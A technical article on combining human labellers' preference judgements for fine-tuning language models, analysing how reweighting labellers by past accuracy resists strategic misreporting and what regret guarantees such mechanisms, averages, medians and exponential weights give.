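# Strategic and adversarial human labellers in preference aggregation: online reweighting and regret guarantees

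## How several people's preferences become one training signal

Preference aggregation combines many people's judgements into one signal for training a language model. A developer shows pairs of responses to labellers (also called annotators, workers or experts), asks which response is better, and trains the model to produce more of what they chose. Most training methods take these answers at face value. But labellers may be tired, distort their answers for personal gain, or want to damage the model, and the developer usually cannot tell which from a single answer. One remedy from online learning theory is to keep a score for each labeller, shift influence towards those whose past answers proved accurate, and prove sublinear regret, which means that in the long run the combined answer does nearly as well as the best single labeller would have done.

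### From comparisons to a trained model

The developer starts by collecting a large set of comparisons. For each one, he has a model write two responses to a prompt (a question or an instruction), asks a labeller which he prefers, and records the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and gathered human rankings of model outputs on about 33,000 prompts. The paper concedes that the procedure aligned the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and the researchers. The labels are judgements rather than facts, and as the chapter on preference data in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)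 notes, people make them under instructions and time pressure, two reasonable labellers may disagree, and a labeller may reward a confident answer that is wrong.

In the older of the two main methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first fits a reward model, a network that gives every response a score $r$. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B at

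$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a chance of about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, then trains the language model by reinforcement learning to write responses with high scores. The developer subtracts a penalty when the language model drifts too far from where it started, because the scores are only reliable for text similar to what the labellers saw.

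*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. It proved that the language model already contains an implicit score for each response, equal to a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the new model to its probability under the starting model. Developers can put this score into the Bradley–Terry formula and train on the comparisons directly. The size of each training step depends on how strongly the model's current ranking disagrees with the label, so a false label causes a large update when the model already ranks the pair correctly and with confidence.

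Neither formula includes the labeller's identity. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach as pooling all feedback anonymously. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, treats each label as a draw from the preferences of a whole population. Pooling is not neutral because, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it yields a score that reflects an aggregation rule, which the sampling scheme and the loss function fix without anyone having chosen it as a rule. Any method that reweights labellers must first remove the anonymity, since the developer must know who gave which answer.

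### What the average does with an extreme report

People who label the same pair of responses often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 response pairs with four annotations each, and found real disagreement on about 39% of pairs, after setting aside those where everyone had only a slight preference or none. The developer therefore needs a rule for combining the labels. The simplest is to average them, which Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, take to be current practice.

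Suppose five labellers each estimate the probability that response A is better than response B. Four of them report 0.35, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.50. The fifth believes the probability is 0.70 and reports it. The average is 0.47, so the training label leans slightly towards B. Each labeller has a fifth of the influence, so raising any one report by 0.10 raises the average by 0.02, regardless of how accurate that labeller has been in the past.

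If the fifth labeller instead reports 1.00, the average rises to 0.53 and the label leans towards A. His report has the same weight as before, but his honest report did not use all the influence that weight gave him. Hao and Duan give the similar example of a user who rates a response 0 or 10 on a ten-point scale to drag the overall rating towards the one he actually wants. By moving from one end of the scale to the other, one person can shift the average by at most 0.20 among five labellers and 0.01 among a hundred. Exaggeration therefore has the most effect when few people label each pair, which is the usual case.

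Developers do more than take a plain average of labellers' judgements, at least in the better-documented datasets. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five of more than 6,400 labellers judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 to 3. The researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most, discarded the pair if those three lay more than 2 points apart, and otherwise averaged the three and rounded the result. For the earlier *HelpSteer2* (2024), the team and its vendor also removed the work of labellers who consistently disagreed with others, and discarded about half of all annotations overall.

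This kind of filter would keep 0.35, 0.40 and 0.40 from the five labellers above. It discards the fifth labeller's report whether it is 0.70 or 1.00, so he gains nothing by exaggerating. But it also discards his report if he is the only one who is right. The filter measures agreement, so to reward accuracy the developer needs to check the reports against a source other than the labellers.

### What labellers want

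A noisy labeller makes unintentional errors. He may misread the prompt, rush, or give an opinion he doesn't hold because the form requires one. Collecting more labels averages these errors out only if they don't tend in the same direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets were skewed in particular directions. When they filtered out the highly inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

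Strategic labellers misreport for their own gain. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), labellers are strategic agents once they understand the aggregation rule. The developer has some leverage over them because they respond to incentives, and they will be honest if the rule makes honesty their best policy. A rule with this property is called a truthful or incentive-compatible mechanism.

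The threat of losing influence does not in itself deter a malicious labeller, who misreports to do damage regardless of the consequences for himself, so the developer can only limit the damage. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same distinction between two bodies of research. Researchers who study adversarial corruption assume that an attacker alters some fraction of the data, and they look for training methods that tolerate it. Those who study strategic labellers use mechanism design, the part of economics that designs rules for self-interested people.

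"Gain" can mean several things, though, and it is not always clear in the literature which is meant. A labeller may want more weight, meaning a larger say in later rounds. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses pollsters as an example. The website FiveThirtyEight weighted polls in its election forecasts partly by the pollsters' past performance and published the ratings, so a pollster with a low rating could lose future business. Hao and Duan apply this motive to fine-tuning, with a labeller who maximises the sum of his weights over all rounds.

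A labeller may also want money. Hao and Duan's later and longer treatment, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), uses one quantity for "influence or payment", which works if pay rises with weight. As evidence that crowdworkers cheat for money, they report that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, lied on screening questions about their demographics, experience or devices to get better-paid work. Lying to qualify for work is quite different from misreporting which of two responses is better. A worker paid a flat fee per comparison has no financial reason to want more weight. He presumably does best by hurrying, and his answers then look just like those of a noisy labeller.

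Finally, a labeller may want a model closer to his own taste. Kleine Buening and colleagues study a labeller who has his own reward function and cares how well the finished model scores on it. Their example is a person who misreports his preferences during fine-tuning to reinforce narratives he favours. Training is strategyproof if such a person can gain nothing by misreporting, and strategyproof training requires quite different methods from reweighting.

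The fifth labeller shows how these goals can conflict. He believes 0.70 and is considering reporting 1.00. If he wants this one label to lean towards A, exaggerating helps him. If he wants weight, and weight falls with the squared error of his reports, exaggerating hurts him, because given his belief his expected squared error is 0.21 when he reports 0.70 and 0.30 when he reports 1.00. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper opens with a labeller who has the first goal and rates 0 or 10 to pull the total his way, but its theorem is about a labeller who has the second. Kleine Buening and colleagues object on similar grounds that real labellers care more about the resulting model than about the intermediate estimate. A proof that honest reporting is a labeller's best strategy always depends on the goal it assumes, and it does not carry over to a labeller with a different goal.

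Even the standard example of strategic reporting is ambiguous. Weather forecasters have a "wet bias" and will announce, say, a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%. Hao and Duan present this as an attempt to influence a combined forecast. Roughgarden and Schrijvers explain that people dislike being surprised by rain, which suggests that forecasters are pleasing their audience.

### The repeated game

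Past accuracy can guide the weights only if the same labellers return. The mathematical setting for this is prediction with expert advice, which computer scientists have studied since the 1990s. In each round, several experts forecast a yes-or-no event, an algorithm combines their forecasts, and the event happens or doesn't. The algorithm's designer assumes nothing about how good the experts are. In the classical version, the experts have no motives. Roughgarden and Schrijvers added motives by separating what an expert believes from what he reports, and Hao and Duan replaced the experts with labellers.

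One round $t$ of the resulting game, with $N$ labellers and a single prompt, runs as follows.

1. The system shows all labellers the prompt and two responses.
2. Labeller $i$ forms a belief $b_i^t$, the probability he privately holds that the first response is better. Nobody else sees it.
3. He sends in a report $p_i^t$, also between 0 and 1, which may differ from his belief.
4. The system combines the reports, using a weight $w_i^t$ for each labeller:

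$$\bar p^{\,t} = \frac{\sum_i w_i^t \, p_i^t}{\sum_i w_i^t}.$$

5. The system trains the model with $\bar p^{\,t}$ as the label for this pair. Hao and Duan use direct preference optimization for this step.
6. The system learns the verified outcome $o^t$, which is 1 if the first response was in fact better and 0 if it was not, and sets the weights for the next round.

All weights start at 1. A labeller's influence is his weight share, which is his weight divided by the sum of all weights. His influence can therefore grow even when his weight falls, if the others' total weight falls by a larger proportion. When a round has several prompts, Hao and Duan average the losses over them.

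The main example is a navigation service. The prompt asks whether traffic data show congestion on Route A between 5:20 and 5:40 p.m. One response is that they do, the other is that the road is clear, and drivers report what they think. The operator later checks against readings from sensors in the road surface. In the 2024 version, the outcome came from customers' experience with the deployed model. The game as defined needs a single correct answer in every round; whether questions of taste have one is a separate dispute.

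The result now depends on how the system sets the new weights, and a reasonable-looking rule can reward misreporting. In an example from Hao and Duan, a labeller receives weight 1 if his report lies within 0.2 of the outcome, weight 0.5 if it misses by more than 0.2 but no more than 0.5, and weight 0 otherwise. Suppose he believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.6. If he reports 0.6, he misses by 0.4 when the outcome is 1 and by 0.6 when it is 0, so his expected weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If he reports 0.8 or more, he gets full weight whenever the outcome is 1, so his expected weight is at least 0.6. Even reporting 0.5 beats honesty, since he misses by exactly 0.5 and earns weight 0.5 either way. The rule never gives a closer report less weight, yet it makes honesty one of his worst options. Hao and Duan's own rule instead multiplies each weight by a factor that shrinks as the squared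 error grows.

### Regret

To judge a weighting rule over many rounds, one compares it with a labeller whom the system could have followed from the start. Regret after $T$ rounds is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single labeller in hindsight:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\bar p^{\,t} - o^t\right)^2 \;-\; \min_{i} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(b_i^t - o^t\right)^2 .$$

The loss here is quadratic, meaning the squared difference between a forecast and the verified outcome. "In hindsight" means picking the best labeller after seeing all the outcomes, which the system could not do while the game was running.

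The second sum contains beliefs rather than reports, so the system is compared with the best labeller's honest opinion, which it may never have seen. Roughgarden and Schrijvers emphasise this distinction. Guarantees relative to the experts' reports follow from older theorems, but they are of little use if the best-informed expert lied throughout, because the system could match his lies and still fall far short of what he knew. A regret bound for strategic labellers therefore normally needs a proof of truthfulness first, and the bound fails for anyone who is not pursuing the goal that the proof assumes.

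Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, so the average regret per round tends to zero. The usual rate is $\sqrt{T}$. The table compares this with plain averaging in a simple case where one of five labellers always reports the correct outcome with certainty and the other four always report 0.5. The average misses by 0.4 in every round, a loss of 0.16, while the best labeller has zero loss.

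| Rounds | Total regret at rate √T | Per round | Total regret, equal weights | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 | 16 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 0.032 | 160 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,600 | 0.16 |

In the square-root column, the total loss from not knowing in advance whom to trust keeps growing, but by less each round. Under equal weights, it grows by as much in round 10,000 as in round 1, because the rule doesn't respond to the evidence. Hao and Duan prove the general claim that averaging has linear regret by using a harsher case of the same type, in which the other labellers pull the average so far off that every round adds at least one half to the total.

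That is a worst-case result, and averaging can also do well. If one labeller is perfectly right in odd rounds and perfectly wrong in even ones, and another is the reverse, each loses 0.5 per round on average. Their average report is always 0.5, which loses only 0.25 per round, so plain averaging has negative regret. The linear regret result shows that regret under equal weights can grow without limit, but not how often this happens.

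On the weekly cycle that Hao and Duan suggest, it would take about two years to reach the number of rounds in the table's first row, about nineteen years for the second, and nearly two centuries for the third. A developer who reweighted every day would reach 1,000 rounds in under three years, if outcomes arrived daily and the same labellers stayed.

A more basic limit is that regret compares the system only with the best labeller, so it can be low even when that labeller is inaccurate. Suppose all five labellers believe 0.9 on questions where the outcome turns out to be 0. The best of them loses 0.81 per round, the system also loses 0.81, and regret is zero, although answering 0.5 every time would have lost only 0.25. No reweighting rule can fix this, because any weighted average of five 0.9s is 0.9. The developer would have to recruit a more accurate labeller. Regret also measures only the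 error of the labels. Hao and Duan's mechanism changes the labels used in training but not the training procedure, so a bound on $R(T)$ does not by itself bound how often the finished model gives a bad answer to a prompt that no labeller saw.

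## Reweighting labellers by their past accuracy

Hao and Duan's mechanism follows the steps of the repeated game and supplies a formula for the last one. Once the system has labeller $i$'s report $p_{ij}^t$ and the verified outcome $o_j^t$ for each of the round's $m$ prompts, it computes his mean quadratic loss,

$$\ell_i^t = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(p_{ij}^t - o_j^t\right)^2,$$

and multiplies his weight by a factor that falls as this loss rises:

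$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1-\alpha\,\ell_i^t\right).$$

The developer sets the step size $\alpha$ below one half. A labeller who was certain and right on every prompt keeps all his weight. One who was certain and wrong on every prompt loses a fraction $\alpha$ of it, and one who answered 0.5 on every prompt loses a fraction $\alpha/4$. Weights never rise, but a labeller's share of the total weight can. Because the factor multiplying each weight is linear in the quadratic loss, a labeller who wants to keep as much weight as possible does best by reporting his belief.

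Reweighting requires little communication or computation. For 50 labellers and 20 prompts, Hao and Duan estimate about 4 kilobytes of uploads and 4,000 arithmetic operations per round. The main burden is labour, because every labeller must answer every prompt, whereas only a handful of the labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference judged each pair.

The training step is less well specified. The weighted average is a fraction such as 0.85, but the formula Hao and Duan give for direct preference optimization takes only one preferred and one rejected response. Presumably, each pair enters training in both orders, with weight 0.85 on one and 0.15 on the other. If a developer instead marked the likelier response as preferred, averages of 0.57 and 0.85 would produce the same training example, and reweighting would matter only when it moved the average across 0.5.

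### A worked example

Suppose three labellers always report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the outcome is always 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Their losses are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.64 per round, so each update multiplies their weights by 0.998, 0.968 and 0.872.

| Updates | Share of the 0.9 labeller | Share of the 0.6 labeller | Share of the 0.2 labeller | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.57 |
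| 10 | 0.501 | 0.369 | 0.130 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.621 | 0.337 | 0.042 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.821 | 0.178 | 0.001 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.045 | under 0.001 | 0.89 |

The worst labeller loses most of his influence within 20 rounds. Separating the good labeller from the middling one takes much longer, because their losses differ by only 0.15. The middling labeller's share of the total weight rises at first, to about 37%, although his own weight falls in every round. Over the first 50 rounds, the system's regret is about 2.6, compared with 8.9 under equal weights.

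*No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (Sadeghi and Fazel, 2023) describes an earlier, closely related update for forecasters. Weighted-Score Update multiplies each weight by $1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $\bar\ell$ is the weighted average of everyone's losses. Forecasters gain weight when their loss is below this average and lose weight when it is above. The weights always add up to 1, so they are already weight shares. With $\eta = 0.2$, the first update in the example gives shares of 0.351, 0.341 and 0.309, while Hao and Duan's rule gives 0.352, 0.341 and 0.307.

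Weighted-Score Update is truthful for forecasters who care about their share in the next round, and its regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. Hao and Duan obtain the same rate. They write that none of the adaptive schemes they discuss is both truthful and has vanishing average regret in their setting, but the four schemes they analyse do not include Weighted-Score Update. Their additions are the application to fine-tuning and a labeller who cares about the sum of his weights over all rounds.

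### The regret bound

Hao and Duan prove their bound by tracking the sum of all the weights, $W^t$, which starts at $N$. If one labeller is good, that labeller's weight keeps the sum from becoming very small. But the sum shrinks quickly if the labellers with most of the influence keep making large errors. The system's total loss must therefore stay close to the best labeller's.

Assume that all reports are honest, and write $L^*$ for the total loss of the best labeller. After $T$ rounds the sum is at least as large as his weight, which is the product of his $T$ factors. The inequality $\ln(1-x)\ge -x-x^2$, which holds for $x$ between 0 and one half, turns that product into a lower bound:

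$$\ln\frac{W^{T+1}}{N}\;\ge\;-\alpha L^*-\alpha^2T-\ln N .$$

For the upper bound, let $\bar\ell^{\,t}$ be the average of the labellers' losses in round $t$, weighted by their shares. One update multiplies the sum of weights by exactly $1-\alpha\bar\ell^{\,t}$. Hao and Duan use Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, to show that the logarithm of this factor is at most $-\alpha\bar\ell^{\,t}+\alpha^2/8$. Adding up the rounds gives

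$$\ln\frac{W^{T+1}}{N}\;\le\;-\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell^{\,t}+\frac{\alpha^2T}{8}.$$

The lower bound cannot exceed the upper one. Rearranging and dividing by $\alpha$ leaves

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bar\ell^{\,t}-L^*\;\le\;\frac{\ln N}{\alpha}+\frac{9\alpha T}{8}.$$

The first term on the right is large when $\alpha$ is small, because the system is then slow to shift influence away from bad labellers. The second is large when $\alpha$ is large, because the system then reacts too strongly to single rounds. The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which happens at

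$$\alpha=\frac{2}{3}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{T}},$$

and the right-hand side is then $3\sqrt{T\ln N/2}$.

One gap remains. The left-hand side contains the average of the labellers' losses, whereas regret is about the loss of their average report. Squaring is a convex function, so the loss of the average is never the larger of the two. If two labellers with equal weight report 0.9 and 0.5 and the outcome is 1, their losses average 0.13, but their average report of 0.7 loses only 0.09. Therefore

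$$R(T)\;\le\;3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}} .$$

This algebra holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one with no pattern or one an adversary chooses to be as difficult as possible. Hao and Duan need honesty only to replace the labellers' reports with their beliefs. If the labellers report dishonestly, the same steps still give a bound, but only relative to their reports.

The $\alpha^2/8$ term is unnecessary because $\ln(1-\alpha\bar\ell)$ is never more than $-\alpha\bar\ell$. Dropping it lowers the bound by about 6%, to $2\sqrt{T\ln N}$. A more practical problem is that the developer must know $T$ in advance to choose $\alpha$. If he sets $\alpha$ for five labellers and 100 rounds but continues for 10,000, the bound is about 1,359, compared with 269 if he had set it for 10,000.

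### Why averages and medians can fail

Plain averaging is the same rule with $\alpha = 0$. The term $\ln N/\alpha$ is then infinite, so the proof gives no bound. Regret can grow linearly, as in the earlier case of one perfect labeller and four who always report 0.5. In Hao and Duan's harsher case, the average loses at least one half per round. This needs at least four labellers, because with three, two who are always certain and wrong can cause a loss of only 4/9 per round. With a constant smaller than one half, the same argument would work for two or three labellers.

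The median can limit the effect of exaggeration but, like the average, it ignores past accuracy. In the earlier averaging example with five labellers, the median is 0.40 whether the fifth reports 0.70 or 1.00. But with one perfect labeller and four who report 0.5, the median is always 0.5 and loses 0.25 per round, more than the average does. Hao and Duan use a similar case, in which every labeller may be honest, to prove that the median has linear regret.

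In their first paper, Hao and Duan also argued that the median is not truthful, assuming that a labeller wants his own report to be the chosen one. If everyone else reports the same number, his report can be the median only if it matches theirs, so the labellers may all settle on a number that none of them believes. This argument depends heavily on the assumed goal. A labeller who wants the training label to be close to his own belief has no reason to misreport, since misreporting can only leave the median where it is or move it further from what he believes.

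### How many rounds the bound needs

A system that ignored its labellers and always answered 0.5 would lose exactly 0.25 per round, so its regret could never exceed $0.25\,T$. Hao and Duan's bound is lower than this only when

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}<\frac{T}{4},\qquad\text{that is, when } T>72\ln N .$$

That means 116 rounds for 5 labellers and 332 for 100. At the weekly pace Hao and Duan suggest, the developer would wait more than two years with 5 labellers and more than six with 100. With 40, the number of contractors OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the wait would be about five years. Hao and Duan's own fine-tuning experiment runs for 20 rounds, too few for the theorem to give a useful guarantee.

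Verifying more prompts per round does not improve the regret bound. The system averages losses within each round, so a week with 5,000 verified prompts counts the same as a week with one. In practice, a larger batch gives a much more reliable estimate of each labeller's accuracy. A worst-case proof cannot use this, because it must cover the case where a labeller who was accurate on 5,000 prompts this week is useless next week.

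The mechanism can also do much better than its bound. The next table shows this for one perfect labeller and four who always report 0.5, with $\alpha$ set by Hao and Duan's formula.

| Rounds | Step size α | Regret of the mechanism | Proved bound | Regret of equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.120 | 7 | 27 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 0.038 | 21 | 85 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 68 | 269 | 1,600 |

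After 100 rounds the mechanism has less than half the regret of equal weights, although the bound alone would allow it to have more. The actual regret is about a quarter of the bound in every row. It still grows as $\sqrt{T}$ because the recommended step size shrinks as the planned number of rounds grows. A developer who plans for 10,000 rounds therefore takes ten times as long to identify the perfect labeller as one who plans for 100. This delay is strange when one labeller never makes a mistake, and it raises the question of whether the $\sqrt{T}$ growth is necessary.

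### A better rate for honest labellers

If the labellers are honest and the loss is quadratic, a different update keeps regret below a constant however long the game lasts. The system multiplies each weight by the exponential factor $e^{-\eta\ell}$ instead of the linear $1-\alpha\ell$, with $\eta$ fixed. *Averaging Expert Predictions* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1999) analyses this update for a system that predicts with a plain weighted average of the forecasts.

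The argument is shorter than Hao and Duan's. Take one prompt per round. When $\eta$ is at most one half, $e^{-\eta(p-o)^2}$ is a concave function of the report $p$, so the average of the labellers' factors is never larger than the factor that belongs to their average report. With $s_i^t$ for labeller $i$'s weight share,

$$\frac{W^{t+1}}{W^t}=\sum_i s_i^t\,e^{-\eta(p_i^t-o^t)^2}\;\le\;e^{-\eta(\bar p^{\,t}-o^t)^2}.$$

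Multiplying this over all rounds shows that the final sum of weights is at most $N e^{-\eta L}$, where $L$ is the system's total loss. The sum is also at least the best labeller's weight, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$. Taking logarithms with $\eta=\tfrac12$ gives

$$L-L^*\;\le\;2\ln N .$$

The regret bound no longer depends on the number of rounds. It is 3.2 with 5 labellers and 9.2 with 100. In the case from the last table, regret levels off at about 1.7. Hao and Duan's proof uses convexity only at the end, to replace the average loss with the loss of the average. Here the curvature of the quadratic loss tightens the bound in every round where the labellers disagree, because their average report then has a strictly lower loss than the average of their individual losses.

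Vladimir Vovk's Aggregating Algorithm lowers the constant further by keeping the same exponential weights but combining the reports in a more elaborate way than a simple average. For a yes-or-no question, it works out how badly the weighted group would do under each outcome. It then moves its forecast from 0.5 towards the outcome under which the group would do better. According to *Averaging Expert Predictions*, its regret under quadratic loss is at most $\tfrac12\ln N$, which is essentially the best possible. The best possible bounds are somewhat weaker if forecasts are scored by the plain distance between forecast and outcome.

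Vovk and Zhdanov (2007), in *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game*, extended this to questions with more than two answers. They proved that their version stays within $\ln N$ of the best forecaster after every round, and that no method can guarantee less. (They add up the squared errors on all possible answers, which doubles the loss on a yes-or-no question, so their $\ln N$ is the same as $\tfrac12\ln N$ here.)

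They also tested it on bookmakers' odds for 6,473 English football matches and 10,087 tennis matches. The algorithm's total loss stayed close to that of the best bookmaker so far, even though some bookmakers did badly and the best one kept changing. For the tennis data, with four bookmakers, their guarantee is 0.69 in the units used here, compared with about 251 for Hao and Duan's bound with the same number of rounds and forecasters.

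The bookmakers set their odds without considering Vovk and Zhdanov's weights, but a labeller may want more weight. Hao and Duan prove that under exponential weights, such a labeller can gain by misreporting unless his belief is exactly 0, 0.5 or 1. The constant bound then holds only relative to his distorted reports. Hao and Duan's paper gives a regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for exponential weights under honest reporting, which is true, but the constant bound is tighter when the loss is quadratic.

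Keeping the linear factor, which is truthful, and holding $\alpha$ fixed can shift influence to the worse labeller, although it would work well in the last table's example. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and there are two labellers. One always reports 0.5. The other is always certain and is wrong in 24 rounds out of every 100. The second is slightly better, with a total loss of 24 per hundred rounds against 25. But the first keeps $0.95^{100}$, or 0.0059, of their weight over a hundred rounds, while the second keeps $0.8^{24}$, or 0.0047. This happens because the linear factor penalises one complete miss more than four half-misses. Influence slowly shifts to the first labeller, and the system eventually loses 0.01 more per round than it should. Under exponential weights only the total loss counts, so the better labeller always ends up ahead. Shrinking $\alpha$ reduces the distortion but slows learning.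 Hao and Duan do not examine in either paper whether some other truthful rule could also achieve constant regret.

### How quickly a better newcomer rises

The regret theorem assumes that the same $N$ labellers take part throughout. Real labellers come and go, and in 2026 Hao and Duan added a result about someone who joins late. Suppose an established labeller has weight $w_k$ when a newcomer arrives with a smaller weight $w_i$, and that from then on the newcomer's expected loss is lower by at least $\Delta$ in every round. Then the newcomer's expected weight overtakes the established labeller's within

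$$\left\lceil\frac{\ln(w_k/w_i)}{\alpha\,\Delta}\right\rceil$$

rounds. The reason is that each round raises the logarithm of the ratio between their expected weights by at least $\alpha\Delta$ in the newcomer's favour. Because only the logarithm of the initial gap matters, a newcomer who starts with a hundredth of the other's weight needs just twice as long as one who starts with a tenth. Unlike the regret theorem, this proof assumes that outcomes are independent from one round to the next.

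Hao and Duan conclude that the mechanism adapts quickly, but the formula gives long adaptation times. With five labellers, 1,000 planned rounds, a newcomer with a tenth of the leader's weight, and a large gap in loss of 0.1, it gives 609 rounds, or nearly twelve years of weekly updates. With 100 planned rounds it gives 193, which is more than the plan allows. These are upper limits, but they are close to the true figure when the gap is constant and $\alpha$ is small.

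The result also leaves open what weight a newcomer should get. Hao and Duan describe an established labeller's weight as "accumulated", but under their rule every weight starts at 1 and can only fall. A newcomer who started at 1 would therefore have more weight than any established labeller who had ever made an error. In the worked example, the three weights after 50 updates are 0.905, 0.197 and 0.001. If the worst labeller replaced his account with a new one under another name, with weight 1, his share would jump from 0.1% to 48%, and the average report would fall from 0.85 to 0.54. The developer therefore has to give newcomers a low starting weight, but the lower it is, the longer a good newcomer takes to gain influence.

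According to Hao and Duan, the same formula covers an existing labeller who improves, and the waiting time does not depend on how long the leader has been there. The second claim holds only for a given ratio of weights. When both labellers have been present from the start, the ratio depends on their history, because its logarithm is roughly $\alpha$ times the difference in their total past losses. The $\alpha$ then cancels, and the waiting time is roughly that difference divided by $\Delta$. A labeller who was worse by 0.1 per round for 500 rounds must be better by 0.1 per round for about another 500 before the two weights are equal. Similarly, a labeller who was better for 500 rounds and then becomes careless keeps the larger weight for a long time afterwards.

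## Scoring rules that make honest reports pay

The regret bound for Hao and Duan's mechanism applies to labellers' beliefs only if they report them honestly. Whether they do depends on how the update adjusts their weights for errors. Forecasters have studied this problem since at least 1950, when Glenn Brier proposed scoring weather forecasts by their squared error.

### Why squared error rewards honesty

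Take a labeller who believes that the outcome will be 1 with probability $b$, and who reports $p$. His expected quadratic loss is

$$b(1-p)^2+(1-b)p^2=(p-b)^2+b(1-b).$$

The term $b(1-b)$ reflects the labeller's uncertainty and doesn't depend on what he reports. The term $(p-b)^2$ is the expected loss that misreporting adds, and it is zero only when $p=b$. With a belief of 0.8, he expects a loss of 0.16 if he reports honestly, 0.17 if he reports 0.7 or 0.9, and 0.20 if he reports 1.

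A loss is proper if nobody can lower his expected loss by misreporting, and strictly proper if every misreport raises it. Quadratic loss is strictly proper, but absolute loss, the distance between report and outcome, is not. A labeller who believes the probability is 0.8 and reports $p$ has an expected absolute loss of $0.8-0.6p$, so he minimizes it by reporting 1. Logarithmic loss, another common choice, is strictly proper but has no upper limit. A confident enough mistake would make the factor $1-\alpha\ell$ negative, so logarithmic loss doesn't suit an update like Hao and Duan's.

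### From expected loss to expected weight

A proper loss is not enough by itself, because the labeller wants weight rather than a low loss. Under the linear update, his expected weight after one round is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[w^{t+1}\right]=w^t\left(1-\alpha(p-b)^2-\alpha b(1-b)\right).$$

Expected weight decreases linearly with expected loss, so the report that minimises expected loss also maximises expected weight. This also holds when a round has many prompts and the labeller thinks their outcomes are correlated, because the expected value of an average does not depend on correlations between its terms.

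The argument needs one more step for later rounds. A labeller's weight after several rounds is a product of factors, one per round. If he regards the rounds as independent, the expected product equals the product of the expected factors, and honesty maximises each expected factor. Honesty therefore maximises his expected weight in every later round, and also the sum of those expected weights, which Hao and Duan assume he wants to maximise. They cover the later rounds in one sentence of their proof and do not mention independence.

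The rule predates its use in fine-tuning. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, present the same formula as the standard Multiplicative Weights Update. They also note that Roughgarden and Schrijvers' model, in which experts want to maximize their raw weights, is fairly easy to solve with this kind of algorithm when the loss is proper.

A short formula shows when honesty fails. Suppose a small reduction in the labeller's quadratic loss is worth $v_1$ to him if the outcome is 1 and $v_0$ if it is 0. Raising his report slightly reduces his loss in proportion to $1-p$ in one case and increases it in proportion to $p$ in the other. These effects balance at

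$$p^*=\frac{b\,v_1}{b\,v_1+(1-b)\,v_0}.$$

The formula appears, in different notation, in a proof in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021). If $v_1=v_0$, the labeller's best report is his belief. Otherwise he shades his report towards the outcome in which accuracy is worth more to him. The two values are equal for a labeller who wants raw weight if the update is linear and the rounds are independent. Each failure below arises because something makes them unequal.

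### Why exponential weights reward exaggeration

Hedge, the standard name for exponential weights, multiplies a labeller's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is his loss and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This factor flattens out as the loss grows, so a labeller gains more weight by reducing a small loss than he gives up by increasing a large one by the same amount. Suppose he believes the outcome will be 1 with probability 0.8. If he reports 0.9 instead of 0.8, his quadratic loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 when the outcome is 1 and rises from 0.64 to 0.81 when it is 0. The exaggeration raises his expected loss, but under Hedge with $\eta = 1$ it also raises his expected weight.

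In the formula, $v_1$ and $v_0$ are now proportional to $e^{-\eta(1-p)^2}$ and $e^{-\eta p^2}$. Both depend on the report $p$, so we have to solve for it numerically. The table gives the solutions for a belief of 0.8. Its last column bounds the regret for five labellers, measured against their reports, using the constant bound $\ln N/\eta$ for exponential weights under quadratic loss. The proof of that bound requires a rate of at most one half.

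| Learning rate η | Best report | Gain in expected weight | Regret limit against reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.8% | not covered |
| 0.5 | 0.850 | 0.1% | 3.2 |
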